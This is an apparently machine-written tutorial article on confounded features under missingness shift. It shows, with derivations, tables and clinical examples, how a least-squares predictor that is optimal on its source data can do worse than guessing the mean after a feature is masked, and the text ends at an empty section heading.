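# Confounded features under distribution shift: how an optimally fitted predictor can do worse than guessing the mean

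## Features, proxies and prediction error after a shift

A predictive model estimates an unknown quantity, the outcome, from known quantities called features. Analysts fit the model on cases whose outcomes they know and then use it on new ones. A distribution shift occurs when the new cases follow a different statistical pattern from the old. A shift usually reduces accuracy, sometimes so much that a model with the best possible weights for the old cases predicts the new ones worse than always guessing the average outcome. Confounding can lead to this failure. A common cause affects both a feature and the outcome, the model relies on the cause and the feature together, and then the cause is no longer recorded or its link to the feature changes.

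### A change in the records

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) was motivated by medical records from a regional healthcare provider in the United States. Among 121,329 adults with a COVID-19 test, only 40.5% had a vaccination noted in their electronic record. Figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put the true share of adults in the region with at least one dose between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people probably got their dose at a pharmacy or a football stadium that did not report it to the provider.

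Zhou and colleagues then imagine that the provider adds a question about vaccination to its intake form. The recorded vaccination rate would jump even though patients' health had not changed, and any model that uses the vaccination tag would receive different data.

Gaps of this size also appear elsewhere. *Use of Immunization Information Systems in Ascertainment of COVID-19 Vaccinations* (Schneider, Bell and colleagues, 2023) reports on 5.1 million commercially insured Americans under 65. Insurance claims alone showed a dose for 32.8% of them. Adding records from vaccination registries raised the share to 48.1%, and in one state from 21.6% to 46.7%. The people and the period were the same, so the whole difference comes from the choice of records. Even the combined records missed some vaccinated people, and a statistical estimate that included them put the share at 62.5%.

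Missing records can distort conclusions as well as counts. *Durability of the Single-Dose Ad26.COV2.S Vaccine in the Prevention of COVID-19 Infections* compared vaccinated with unvaccinated patients in claims data that missed roughly 40% of vaccinations. Many "unvaccinated" patients had probably been vaccinated, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was. The researchers had to correct for this.

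### Risk and the best possible fit

The source is the distribution on which an analyst fits a predictor, and the target is the distribution on which someone uses it. In the vaccination case the source is the provider's data before the new intake question and the target is its data afterwards. The risk of a predictor $f$ is its expected squared error,

$$r(f) = E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big],$$

where $Y$ is the outcome and $X$ the list of features. Risk always belongs to a stated distribution, so one predictor has a source risk and a target risk.

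Most of the theory concerns linear predictors, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, usually with a constant. Least squares picks the weights with the lowest average squared error. If every variable has mean zero, so that no constant is necessary, the best weights for a whole population are

$$\beta = E[XX^\top]^{-1}\,E[XY].$$

The term $E[XY]$ measures how strongly each feature moves with the outcome. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap between features, so that information shared by two features is not counted twice. A feature's weight therefore depends on which other features are included, and removing one of two correlated features will usually change the right weight for the other.

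An optimal source predictor has the weights this formula gives for the entire source population, so no other weighted sum has a lower source risk. Analysts estimate the weights from samples, which introduces some sampling error. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, call a training procedure consistent if its risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as the sample grows. More source data will bring a consistent procedure closer to the source optimum but will not reduce any difference between the source and target optima. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, likewise say that a large training set does not protect a clinical model when the place of use differs from the place of training. Preventing overfitting, where a model picks up accidental patterns in a small sample, would not solve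 this problem either.

### Why the variance is the benchmark

A squared error is hard to judge alone. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, point out that a mean squared error of 0.7 could belong to an excellent model or a poor one, depending on how widely the outcome varies. The obvious comparison is with a predictor that uses no features at all. If it always predicts the same number $k$, its risk is

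$$E\big[(Y-k)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \big(E[Y]-k\big)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $k$ is the mean outcome, so $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$ is the lowest risk possible without using any features. A model with a higher risk does worse than predicting the mean outcome every time.

The usual way to express the comparison is the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{r(f)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

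On new data, $R^2$ can fall below zero, although many people learn it as the proportion of variance a model explains, which suggests that it cannot. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines it for new data as a comparison between a model and the mean, with a range from minus infinity to 1. A perfect predictor scores 1, the mean scores 0, and a model that predicts worse than the mean scores below zero. The documentation for *r2_score* in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, describes it the same way.

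An optimal source predictor with a constant cannot have a negative $R^2$ on the source. Least squares minimizes the source error over all weights and constants, including zero weights with the constant set to the source mean, so the fitted predictor does at least as well as guessing that mean. The predictor is not fitted to the target, so its $R^2$ there can be negative.

### Causes, proxies and masks

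A causal feature here means one that affects both the outcome and another feature, called its proxy. The proxy is a noisy function of the causal feature. The model may receive both features as inputs, whereas in ordinary statistical usage a proxy stands in for something that can't be measured. The proxy may also have its own effect on the outcome.

In an example from Butler and colleagues, a model predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years, and one of its features is a prescription for donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms. Symptom severity is the causal feature, and the prescription is a proxy for it. At a cautious clinic, doctors prescribe donepezil only once symptoms are advanced, so a prescription is a strong sign of severe dementia to come. The same prescription is much weaker evidence at a clinic where doctors prescribe at the first signs.

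Severity is a confounder here because it creates an association between prescription and outcome on top of any effect the drug has. If the model also has a good measure of severity, least squares can separate the two contributions and give the prescription a weight that reflects only the drug's effect. Without that measure, the best weight for the prescription combines both contributions.

Masking replaces a feature's value with a constant, usually zero. Zhou and colleagues write the visible features as $\tilde X = X \odot \xi$, where $\xi$ has a 1 for each value that is kept and a 0 for each value that is masked, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. A feature's missingness rate is the probability that it is masked. A missingness indicator, $1-\xi$, is a recorded flag that distinguishes masked values from real ones.

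The flag matters because zero is often a legitimate value, such as "no" in a yes/no field. Some records do distinguish "unknown" from "no". *Assessing the Immunization Information System and Electronic Health Record interface accuracy* (2023) covers 4,114 adults at a primary care practice whose vaccination status was "unknown", and a search of the local registries found that 44% of them had already had a vaccine. An "unknown" entry warns a doctor that the information is missing. The provider in the vaccination case had no such warning, because the absence of a tag could mean either "no" or "unknown".

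A missing value can also be informative. Catoire and colleagues give the example of a patient with a head injury who cannot say whether they take blood thinners; the missing answer is itself evidence of a brain injury. Zhou and colleagues mostly leave such cases out. They assume that masking is random, independent of the outcome and of every feature, and that its rate is constant within each place but may differ between places.

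### When the inputs change and when the rule changes

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the features, $P(X)$, changes while the rule that connects them to the outcome, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model fitted on younger patients and used on older ones, provided that patients with the same features face the same risk in both groups. Many authors call a change in the rule concept shift. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) illustrates both with a company that predicts which customers will leave. A marketing campaign that brings in a different mix of customers produces a covariate shift. A concept shift occurs if a behaviour that used to go with leaving now goes with staying.

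Which repairs can work depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the average outcome for each combination of features stays the same, so the ideal predictor does too. A linear model may still need refitting if the true relationship is curved, because the best straight line through a curve depends on where most of the cases lie. The standard remedy is to give more weight to source cases that are common in the target. This reweighting cannot correct a model when the rule relating features to outcomes has changed. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there gives different readings for the same patient. The investigators see that the inputs differ and reweight the cases, but get almost no improvement because the measurements needed recalibrating.

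Missingness shift falls between the two. Zhou and colleagues define it as a shift in which only the masking changes, while the joint distribution of the complete features and the outcome stays the same across source and target. *Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues, 2024) lists everyday reasons for it: a scan becomes cheaper and doctors order more of them, a guideline changes, or staff change what they write down because the model has been introduced. Because the distribution of the outcome does not change, $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$, and therefore the benchmark, is the same in source and target.

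It would be natural to expect the rule to survive too, since nothing about the patients has changed. With unflagged zeros it does not, and a made-up hospital shows why. Suppose that 80% of its patients have had a vaccine and that 2% of these patients later need admission, against 10% of the rest. At first half of all vaccinations never reach the record, at random, and each missing one appears as a "no". Then the hospital adds an intake question, after which only one in ten goes unrecorded. The rest is arithmetic:

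| | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a recorded "yes" | 40% | 72% |
| Patients with a recorded "no" | 60% | 28% |
| Share of recorded "no" who had a vaccine | 67% | 29% |
| Admission rate, recorded "yes" | 2% | 2% |
| Admission rate, recorded "no" | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| Admission rate, all patients | 3.6% | 3.6% |

A recorded "yes" means the same thing in both periods, but a recorded "no" used to mean that the patient was probably vaccinated and the hospital had no record of it, and now means that the patient is probably unvaccinated. Both the distribution of the visible feature and its relationship to the outcome have changed, so this is not a covariate shift. It would become one if the hospital flagged the missing entries, as Zhou and colleagues prove.

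If the adults in the real provider's files were vaccinated at the region's rate and every tag was correct, the same arithmetic implies that between 59% and 84% of those without a tag had been vaccinated. This range is only a rough guide, because people who come in for a test may differ from the rest of the region.

If the made-up hospital keeps its old rule after the change, the rule's $R^2$ rises from 0.005 to 0.011 because the records have improved. A rule refitted to the new records would reach 0.019. (All these values are tiny because admission is rare and the rule has only one feature.) The excess risk is the difference in risk between the predictor in use and the best one available on the target. A hospital that tracked only its own past performance would not detect it.

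In the reverse case, the hospital fits its rule while the question is on the form and then drops the question. The rule predicts a 7.7% admission rate for the 60% of patients with a recorded "no", whose real rate is 4.7%. Its $R^2$ falls to −0.011, so predicting the mean of 3.6% for everybody would be more accurate. Much of this error comes from overestimating total admissions. The rule's predictions average 5.4% across all patients, and anyone who compared that with the actual admission rate would notice the difference. In Zhou and colleagues' two-feature example, such a comparison would not reveal the error, because every variable averages zero, but the source predictor can still do worse than the mean by an arbitrarily large factor.

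## The two-feature example, step by step

The example, which Zhou and colleagues call "Confounded Features", has a causal feature $X_1$, a proxy $X_2$ and an outcome $Y$. Three equations generate them:

$$X_1=\nu_1,\qquad X_2=aX_1+\nu_2,\qquad Y=bX_1+cX_2+\nu_Y.$$

The three noise terms $\nu$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The link $a$ is how strongly the causal feature $X_1$ drives the proxy $X_2$. The direct weights $b$ and $c$ are the effects of $X_1$ and $X_2$ on the outcome $Y$. Because $X_1$ affects $Y$ both directly and through $X_2$, raising $X_1$ by one unit changes $Y$ by $b+ac$ on average.

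In the source, the predictor receives both features for everyone. In the target, the recorded value of $X_1$ is always zero, while $X_2$ is recorded correctly. The three equations hold in both the source and the target.

Ordinary practice can cause a model to lose a feature for every case. Catoire and colleagues warn that missingness shift may occur especially when developers avoid gaps in their own data by including measures that will be unavailable at deployment. For example, a research team might fit a model with a blood test that every study participant took, then give the model to clinics that never order the test.

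Few researchers have studied how to adapt a predictor to a missingness shift. *Domain Adaptation under MNAR Missingness* (2025), which considers values that go missing for reasons related to the values themselves, cites Zhou and colleagues' paper as the only earlier work on the problem.

### The source weights

The least-squares formula $\beta=E[XX^\top]^{-1}E[XY]$ needs two ingredients. $X_1$ has variance 1, $X_2$ has variance $a^2+1$, and their covariance is $a$, so

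$$E[XX^\top]=\begin{bmatrix}1&a\\a&a^2+1\end{bmatrix},\qquad E[XX^\top]^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}a^2+1&-a\\-a&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The inverse is this simple because the determinant, $(a^2+1)-a^2$, equals 1. Multiplying the outcome equation by each feature in turn and taking averages gives the other ingredient:

$$E[XY]=\begin{bmatrix}b+ac\\ab+c(a^2+1)\end{bmatrix}.$$

In the product of the two, every term with an $a$ in it cancels:

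$$\beta^s=\begin{bmatrix}(a^2+1)(b+ac)-a\,(ab+a^2c+c)\\-a(b+ac)+ab+a^2c+c\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}b\\c\end{bmatrix}.$$

Least squares has recovered the coefficients that generate the outcome. The only error left is $\nu_Y$, so the source risk is 1. No nonlinear or larger model could do better, since $bX_1+cX_2$ is the true mean outcome for every pair of feature values. A test on fresh source data would confirm the fit.

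### The best weight without the causal feature

In the target only $X_2$ varies. The formula for a single feature is its average product with the outcome divided by its variance:

$$\beta^t_2=\frac{ab+c(a^2+1)}{a^2+1}=c+\frac{ab}{1+a^2}.$$

The second term, $d$, is the omitted-variable term. It follows from a general result that the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) presents as Cochran's formula. Dropping one of two features changes the remaining feature's weight by the dropped feature's old weight times the slope from a regression of the dropped feature on the remaining one. Here the old weight is $b$ and the slope is $a/(1+a^2)$.

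Econometricians call $d$ omitted-variable bias because they usually want to estimate $c$, the proxy's own effect, and $d$ distorts that estimate. A forecaster wants to predict the outcome, and once $X_1$ is gone, $X_2$ is the only evidence about $X_1$. The correct weight for prediction in the target is therefore $c+d$, which uses that evidence, rather than $c$.

A feature's fitted weight and its causal effect can even have opposite signs. In a simulation of automated insulin delivery in *From Prediction to Practice* (2026), each extra unit of basal insulin was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher afterwards, because the controller gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising. When the researchers varied only the insulin, each extra unit lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. A predictor with the dose as its only input would still need a positive weight on it.

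### Comparing the error with the variance

Substituting the equation for $X_2$ into the one for $Y$ leaves only independent noises, whose variances add:

$$Y=(b+ac)\nu_1+c\,\nu_2+\nu_Y,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(Y)=(b+ac)^2+c^2+1.$$

The source predictor still computes $bX_1+cX_2$ in the target, but its $X_1$ now reads zero, so it predicts $cX_2$. Its error and risk are

$$Y-cX_2=bX_1+\nu_Y,\qquad r^t(\beta^s)=b^2+1.$$

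The risk depends on $b$, the direct effect of the causal feature. The outcome variance depends on $b+ac$, its total effect. If the route through the proxy opposes the direct one, the outcome can vary little while the predictor's error stays large. Zhou and colleagues choose $a=-b/c$, which makes the total effect zero:

$$\frac{r^t(\beta^s)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}=\frac{b^2+1}{c^2+1}.$$

This ratio has no upper limit. With $c=1$, it is 50.5 when $b=10$ and about 5,000 when $b=100$.

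Zhou and colleagues also give a simpler example, "Redundant Features", in which the two features are identical copies of one quantity. The source records almost always lack the first copy, and the target records almost always lack the second. In the limit, the source predictor puts all its weight on the second copy, receives only zeros in the target, and predicts the mean for everybody, so its risk rises only to $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$. In Confounded Features, the predictor still receives a real feature in the target but gives it a weight that suited the source, so it can do worse than predicting the mean.

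### A case with numbers

Let $b=3$, $c=1$ and $a=-3$. The equations become

$$X_2=-3X_1+\nu_2,\qquad Y=3X_1+X_2+\nu_Y.$$

The causal feature raises the outcome by 3 directly and lowers it by 3 through the proxy. These effects cancel, so $Y=\nu_2+\nu_Y$, which has variance 2. Without $X_1$, the best weight on $X_2$ is $1-9/10=0.1$. The average product of $X_2$ and $Y$ is 1 and the variance of $X_2$ is 10, so the lowest target risk achievable with $X_2$ alone is $2-1^2/10=1.9$.

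| Predictor | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Source risk | Target risk | Target $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source predictor | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 | −4 |
| Target-optimal predictor | 0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.05 |
| Mean outcome | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The source predictor has an $R^2$ of 0.5 in the source. In the target, its squared error is five times that of always guessing zero.

The average prediction stays at zero, but the variance of the predictions rises from 1 in the source to 10 in the target, where the outcome has a variance of only 2. The predictions still correlate weakly with the outcome, at 0.22. Dividing every prediction by ten would give the target-optimal predictor.

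### One person in both settings

Take a person with $X_1=1$ and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no noise. The proxy is then −3 and the outcome is $3-3=0$.

In the source, the predictor receives the pair $(1,-3)$ and computes $3\times1+1\times(-3)=0$, which is correct. In the target, it receives $(0,-3)$ for the same person and predicts −3. The outcome is still 0, so the squared error is 9. The target-optimal predictor would have output −0.3, for a squared error of 0.09.

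In the source, the prediction of −3 is correct for people with a record of $(0,-3)$, whose causal feature is average and whose proxy is low by chance. Such people are rare, because $\nu_2$ has to fall three standard deviations below its mean. In the target, $X_1$ is recorded as zero for everyone, but the predictor still treats the zero as a measurement. A proxy of −3 is less than one standard deviation from average there. People with that proxy value have an average true $X_1$ of 0.9, which adds 2.7 to the outcome and brings its expected value to −0.3.

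### Dividing up the target risk

The risk of 10 has three sources, and only one of them is the fault of the weights. To separate them, split the causal feature into the part that the proxy can predict and a remainder $U$:

$$X_1=\frac{a}{1+a^2}X_2+U,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(U)=\frac{1}{1+a^2}.$$

The remainder is uncorrelated with $X_2$. *Linear Model and Extensions* uses the same substitution to derive Cochran's formula. Putting it into the source predictor's target error, $bX_1+\nu_Y$, gives

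$$Y-cX_2=\nu_Y+bU+dX_2.$$

These terms are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to the whole risk:

$$b^2+1=1+\frac{b^2}{1+a^2}+\frac{a^2b^2}{1+a^2}.$$

With the numbers of the example, this is $10=1+0.9+8.1$.

The target-optimal predictor's error of 1.9 has two parts. Noise in the outcome contributes 1, as it did to the source predictor's error in the source. The information lost with $X_1$ contributes the other 0.9, which no predictor that has only $X_2$ can avoid.

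The remaining 8.1 is the excess risk, which comes from giving $X_2$ a weight of 1 when 0.1 would be best. Zhou and colleagues compute excess risk from the gap between the two sets of weights:

$$r^t(\beta^s)-r^t(\beta^t)=(\beta^s-\beta^t)^\top E[\tilde X\tilde X^\top](\beta^s-\beta^t).$$

Only the weight on the visible feature matters here, because the other feature always reads zero. The gap is 0.9 and the variance of $X_2$ is 10, so the excess risk is $0.9^2\times10=8.1$. The same gap would add much less risk if the feature barely varied.

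Losing the information in $X_1$ accounts for only a small part of the risk of 10, but that information provided nearly all of the predictor's benefit. In the source, the two features together reduced the risk from 2 to 1. Without $X_1$, the lowest achievable risk is 1.9. Refitting would therefore make the predictor only slightly better than guessing the mean in the target.

### Why the fit was right

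The source predictor adds $3X_1$ to $X_2$. Each of these contributions is large, with variances of 9 and 10, but their sum is small:

$$3X_1+X_2=3X_1+(-3X_1+\nu_2)=\nu_2.$$

The proxy's noise, $\nu_2$, is the only part of either feature that affects the outcome. The predictor isolates it by giving the causal feature, $X_1$, a weight of 3, which cancels the $-3X_1$ in the proxy. When $X_1$ is recorded as zero, the proxy's $-3X_1$ is no longer cancelled and enters the prediction.

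*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an even simpler example of the same subtraction. One feature is a signal plus interference and the other is the interference alone, so weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal perfectly. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), call the second kind of feature a suppressor variable, which improves predictions without being predictive itself. They imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need age to interpret a reading.

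In the numerical case, $X_1$ plays this statistical role because it has zero correlation with the outcome but the larger weight. Unlike Haufe and colleagues' suppressors, it affects the outcome, by two routes that offset each other. An analyst who screened the features one at a time would probably discard $X_1$. That would nearly double the source risk, from 1 to 1.9, but would also protect the predictor completely against the loss of $X_1$.

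Control systems routinely produce near-perfect cancellation, as Kennaway (2015) points out in *When causation does not imply correlation*. A thermostat offsets the weather, cruise control offsets hills, and the body offsets heat and cold. Kennaway raises this as an objection to faithfulness, an assumption behind many methods for inferring causes from data. Faithfulness rules out exact cancellation because almost any change in the coefficients would destroy it. In one of Kennaway's simulations, the controlled variable is the sum of an outside disturbance and the controller's output. The disturbance has a correlation of −0.999 with the output but only 0.043 with the controlled variable, which it directly affects. Kennaway treats the second figure as indistinguishable from zero.

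We can calculate the effect of masking from Kennaway's published figures, although Kennaway was not studying prediction. A predictor that estimates the controlled variable from the disturbance and the output would give each a weight of 1 and make no error. If its disturbance input were then always set to zero, its error would equal the disturbance, whose standard deviation is 23.2 times that of the controlled variable. The risk would therefore be about 538 times the outcome variance.

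The causal order in that system differs slightly from the one in Zhou and colleagues' example, because a thermostat reacts to the temperature of the room and not to the weather itself, but the weights fail in the same way. On a freezing day the heating runs hard and the room stays at its usual temperature. A predictor whose outdoor sensor is stuck at the average would include the warming from the heating but not the cooling from the weather, and would forecast a very hot room.

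## When the error exceeds the variance of the outcome

Zhou and colleagues set $a=-b/c$ to prove that the loss has no upper limit. For any given $b$ and $c$, this is also the worst possible link, because it minimizes the outcome variance, $(b+ac)^2+c^2+1$. With another link, the same predictor may do only slightly worse than guessing the mean, or much better, depending on the omitted-variable term $d$.

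### The sign-and-size condition

Once the causal feature reads zero for everyone, every linear predictor amounts to some weight $w$ on the proxy. Its risk in the target is

$$r^t(w)=r_{\min}+(1+a^2)\,(w-c-d)^2,$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest risk achievable with the proxy alone and $1+a^2$ is the proxy's variance. A graph of this risk against $w$ is a parabola with its lowest point at $c+d$. The source predictor uses $w=c$, at a distance of $|d|$ from the lowest point. Guessing the mean is the same as using $w=0$, at a distance of $|c+d|$. The source predictor therefore loses to the mean exactly when the best weight is closer to zero than to $c$:

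$$d^2>(c+d)^2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c^2+2cd<0.$$

For this to happen, $d$ must have the opposite sign to $c$ and more than half its size. Multiplying by the proxy's variance and writing out $d$ puts the condition in terms of the original coefficients. The source predictor does worse than the mean when

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)-r^t(\beta^s)=c^2(1+a^2)+2abc<0.$$

The first term is never negative, so $abc$ must be negative. In causal terms, the direct effect of $X_1$ on the outcome, $b$, and its effect through the proxy, $ac$, must have opposite signs.

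Opposite signs are not enough, because $d=b\cdot a/(1+a^2)$ and the fraction $a/(1+a^2)$ never exceeds one half in size. It reaches one half at $a=\pm1$ and shrinks on either side. If the link is weak, the proxy contains little information about $X_1$. If the link is very strong, the proxy is an excellent guide to $X_1$, but a one-unit difference in the proxy corresponds to only a small difference in $X_1$, so the weight needs little correction. Since $|d|$ is at most $|b|/2$, it can exceed $|c|/2$ only if $|b|>|c|$. When $b$ is large enough, the harmful links are those between

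$$a=-\frac{b}{c}-\sqrt{\frac{b^2}{c^2}-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad a=-\frac{b}{c}+\sqrt{\frac{b^2}{c^2}-1}.$$

With $b=3$ and $c=1$, this range runs from about −5.83 to −0.17.

Zhou and colleagues' proof requires a large $b$ and a small $c$, even though a small $c$ means that the predictor gives the proxy little weight. When $b=3$, $c=0.1$ and $a=-30$, for example, the proxy has a variance of 901, so even a weight of 0.1 produces predictions with a variance of 9, while the outcome's variance is 1.01. The target risk is 9.9 times the outcome variance, close to the limit of $b^2+1=10$ for this value of $b$. At $c=0$ exactly, the predictor ignores the proxy, predicts zero for everyone and has the same risk as guessing the mean.

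### When the noises differ in size

The rule $|b|>|c|$ depends on the units of measurement and holds only when $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ have the same variance. Let their standard deviations be $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The proxy's variance becomes $a^2\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$, the omitted-variable term becomes

$$d=\frac{ab\,\sigma_1^2}{a^2\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2},$$

and the sign-and-size condition is the same as before. The largest possible $|d|$ is now $|b|\sigma_1/(2\sigma_2)$, so harm requires

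$$|b|\,\sigma_1>|c|\,\sigma_2.$$

The left side is the spread in the outcome that the causal feature produces directly, and the right side is the spread that the proxy's own noise produces. A less noisy proxy, with a smaller $\sigma_2$, makes the condition easier to meet. For example, let $b=0.5$, $c=1$, $a=-0.5$ and $\sigma_1=1$, and let the other two noises have standard deviations of 0.1. Although $b$ is smaller than $c$, the target risk is 0.26, thirteen times the outcome variance of 0.02.

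The outcome's own noise, $\nu_Y$, adds the same amount to the risk and to the outcome variance, so it cannot change which is larger, but it can make the difference proportionally small. In the case with $b=3$, $c=1$ and $a=-3$, raising the variance of $\nu_Y$ from 1 to 100 raises the risk from 10 to 109 and the outcome variance from 2 to 101. The outcome is then mostly noise, and the predictor's risk is only 8% higher than that of guessing the mean.

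### The same error against different benchmarks

The target risk, $b^2+1$, does not contain $a$. Changing the link while holding $b=3$ and $c=1$ therefore leaves the error at 10 and changes only the variance it has to beat. (In each row below, the link is the same in source and target.)

| Link $a$ | Outcome variance | Source $R^2$ | Target risk | Target $R^2$ | Best proxy weight | Lowest target risk |
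|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38 | 0.97 | 10 | 0.74 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 11 | 0.91 | 10 | 0.09 | 1 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 10.41 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 9.91 |
| −1 | 6 | 0.83 | 10 | −0.67 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| −3 | 2 | 0.50 | 10 | −4 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| −10 | 51 | 0.98 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.09 |

Source accuracy is a poor guide to target accuracy. At $a=-1$, the predictor explains 83% of the variance in the source but does worse than guessing the mean in the target.

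The links $a=3$ and $a=-3$ give the source predictor the same excess risk, 8.1, and refitting would reduce its risk to 1.9 in both cases. Yet its $R^2$ is 0.74 when $a=3$ and −4 when $a=-3$. For people whose proxy reads 3, the source predictor predicts an outcome of 3 under both links, because its weight on the proxy is 1. If $a=3$, these people have an average $X_1$ of 0.9 and an average outcome of $2.7+3=5.7$. If $a=-3$, their average $X_1$ is −0.9 and their average outcome is $-2.7+3=0.3$. The prediction is off by 2.7 in both cases, but a guess of zero would be off by 5.7 in the first and by only 0.3 in the second.

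When $d$ has the same sign as $c$, as it does at $a=3$, the source predictor gives the proxy too little weight. It doesn't use all of the proxy's information, but it always beats guessing the mean, because guessing the mean gives the proxy zero weight and $c$ lies between zero and the best weight.

Beating the mean is a low standard, as the last row shows. At $a=-10$ the predictor's $R^2$ in the target is 0.80, which many analysts would accept, but refitting would remove 8.9 of its risk of 10 and raise the $R^2$ to 0.98. A link of −0.1 gives the same $d$ and the same best weight, but the excess risk is only 0.09 because the proxy's variance is 1.01 instead of 101. A team deciding what to do with a deployed model needs to know its excess risk as well as its $R^2$.

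### Overshoot and reversal

A predictor can lose to the mean because its predictions are too extreme or because they point the wrong way. Both faults show up in the ratio of the best weight to the weight in use,

$$s=\frac{c+d}{c}=1+\frac{d}{c},$$

the number by which one would have to multiply every prediction to make it optimal. The source predictor loses to the mean whenever $s$ is below one half. Between zero and one half it overshoots: high predictions still go with high outcomes, but the differences between predictions are at least twice as large as they should be. Below zero, high predictions go with low outcomes, and the ranking has reversed.

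At $a=-3$, $s$ is 0.1 and the predictor overshoots. At $a=-1$, $s$ is −0.5. The equations are then

$$X_2=-X_1+\nu_2,\qquad Y=3X_1+X_2+\nu_Y.$$

People with a proxy of 2 have an average $X_1$ of −1, so their average outcome is $-3+2=-1$, but the source predictor predicts +2. A higher proxy means a higher outcome when $X_1$ is known, but when $X_1$ is hidden, a higher proxy is mainly a sign that $X_1$ is low, and $X_1$ has a larger effect on the outcome.

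Reversal requires $|d|>|c|$. With equal noise variances, this condition becomes $|b|>2|c|$, so a causal feature with a direct weight between one and two times the proxy's can cause overshoot but never reversal. For $b=3$ and $c=1$, reversal occurs for links between about −2.62 and −0.38. Overshoot occurs in the rest of the harmful range, from −5.83 to −2.62 and from −0.38 to −0.17. At the boundaries between the two, the proxy is uncorrelated with the outcome and the best weight is zero.

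Ranking measures react very differently to these faults. One such measure is the share of pairs that the predictor puts in the right order: pick two people at random and check whether the one with the higher prediction has the higher outcome. For normally distributed variables this share is

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between prediction and outcome. At $a=-3$ the share falls from 75% in the source to 57% in the target. At $a=-1$ it falls from 87% to 41%, worse than tossing a coin. Multiplying all predictions by a positive number does not change their order, so the 57% is already the best ranking that the proxy alone can provide. A team that monitored only a ranking measure would see a weak but useful model and miss the fact that its squared error was five times that of guessing the mean. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the standard ranking measure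 for yes/no outcomes, has the same blind spot. It does catch reversal, by dropping below one half.

Classification accuracy depends on where the cut-off lies. If the task is to say whether each person's outcome is above or below average, only the sign of the prediction matters, and the formula above also gives the share of correct answers: 57% under overshoot and 41% under reversal. Cut-offs away from the average bring the size of the predictions into play. Suppose that a clinic flags everyone with a prediction above 2 in order to find the people whose outcome will exceed 2. These are the results for the two links:

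| | Overshoot ($a=-3$) | Reversal ($a=-1$) |
|---|---|---|
| People with an outcome above 2 | 8% | 21% |
| People the clinic flags | 26% | 8% |
| Share of flagged people with an outcome above 2 | 12% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 73% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 92% | 79% |

Under overshoot, the clinic flags more than three times as many people as it should, though those it flags are at somewhat higher risk than average. Under reversal, it flags people who are less than half as likely as the average person to have a high outcome. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it is nearly the same in both columns. It even falls further below the accuracy of flagging nobody under overshoot than under reversal, although the ranking is still sound under overshoot.

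Dividing the predictions by ten fully repairs the predictor at $a=-3$. Shrinking predictions towards the mean is a common precaution against overconfident models, but at $a=-1$ it can do no better than predicting the mean. Repairing the predictor there requires multiplying its predictions by −0.5, and few analysts would reverse the sign of a model's predictions without outcome data from the target.

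### Omitted variables

Econometricians routinely use the sign of $d$, which is the sign of $b$ times the sign of $a$. An analyst who can guess both signs can therefore tell whether leaving out $X_1$ pushes the proxy's coefficient up or down. If the coefficient moves away from zero, a regression on the proxy alone exaggerates the proxy's own effect. If the coefficient moves towards zero or past it, the regression understates the effect or gets its direction wrong. A predictor that has kept the correct effect, $c$, can do worse than the mean after losing $X_1$ only in this second case.

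The insulin simulation shows how large $d$ can be. If insulin's own effect on glucose (−11.5) stands for $c$ and the observed association (+65.5) for $c+d$, then $d$ is 77, almost seven times the size of $c$ and opposite in sign. Because it had learned the drug's true effect, a forecaster that then lost the glucose readings used to set each dose would predict lower glucose after higher doses, even though the patients who received those doses tended to have higher glucose.

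*Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood, 2000) shows that researchers measure all three effects in the same way, by adding a third variable to a regression and recording how much the original relationship changes. A mediator lies on the causal path between the other two variables, while a confounder influences both. MacKinnon and colleagues conclude that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and that researchers can distinguish them only on conceptual grounds.

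For masking, this condition is easy to check, even without knowing which feature causes which. Since only the masking differs between source and target, an analyst can estimate $c$ and $c+d$ from source data alone by fitting one regression with $X_1$ and one without it. If including $X_1$ more than doubles the proxy's weight or reverses its sign, the full model will do worse than the mean wherever $X_1$ is always recorded as zero.

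### Suppressors

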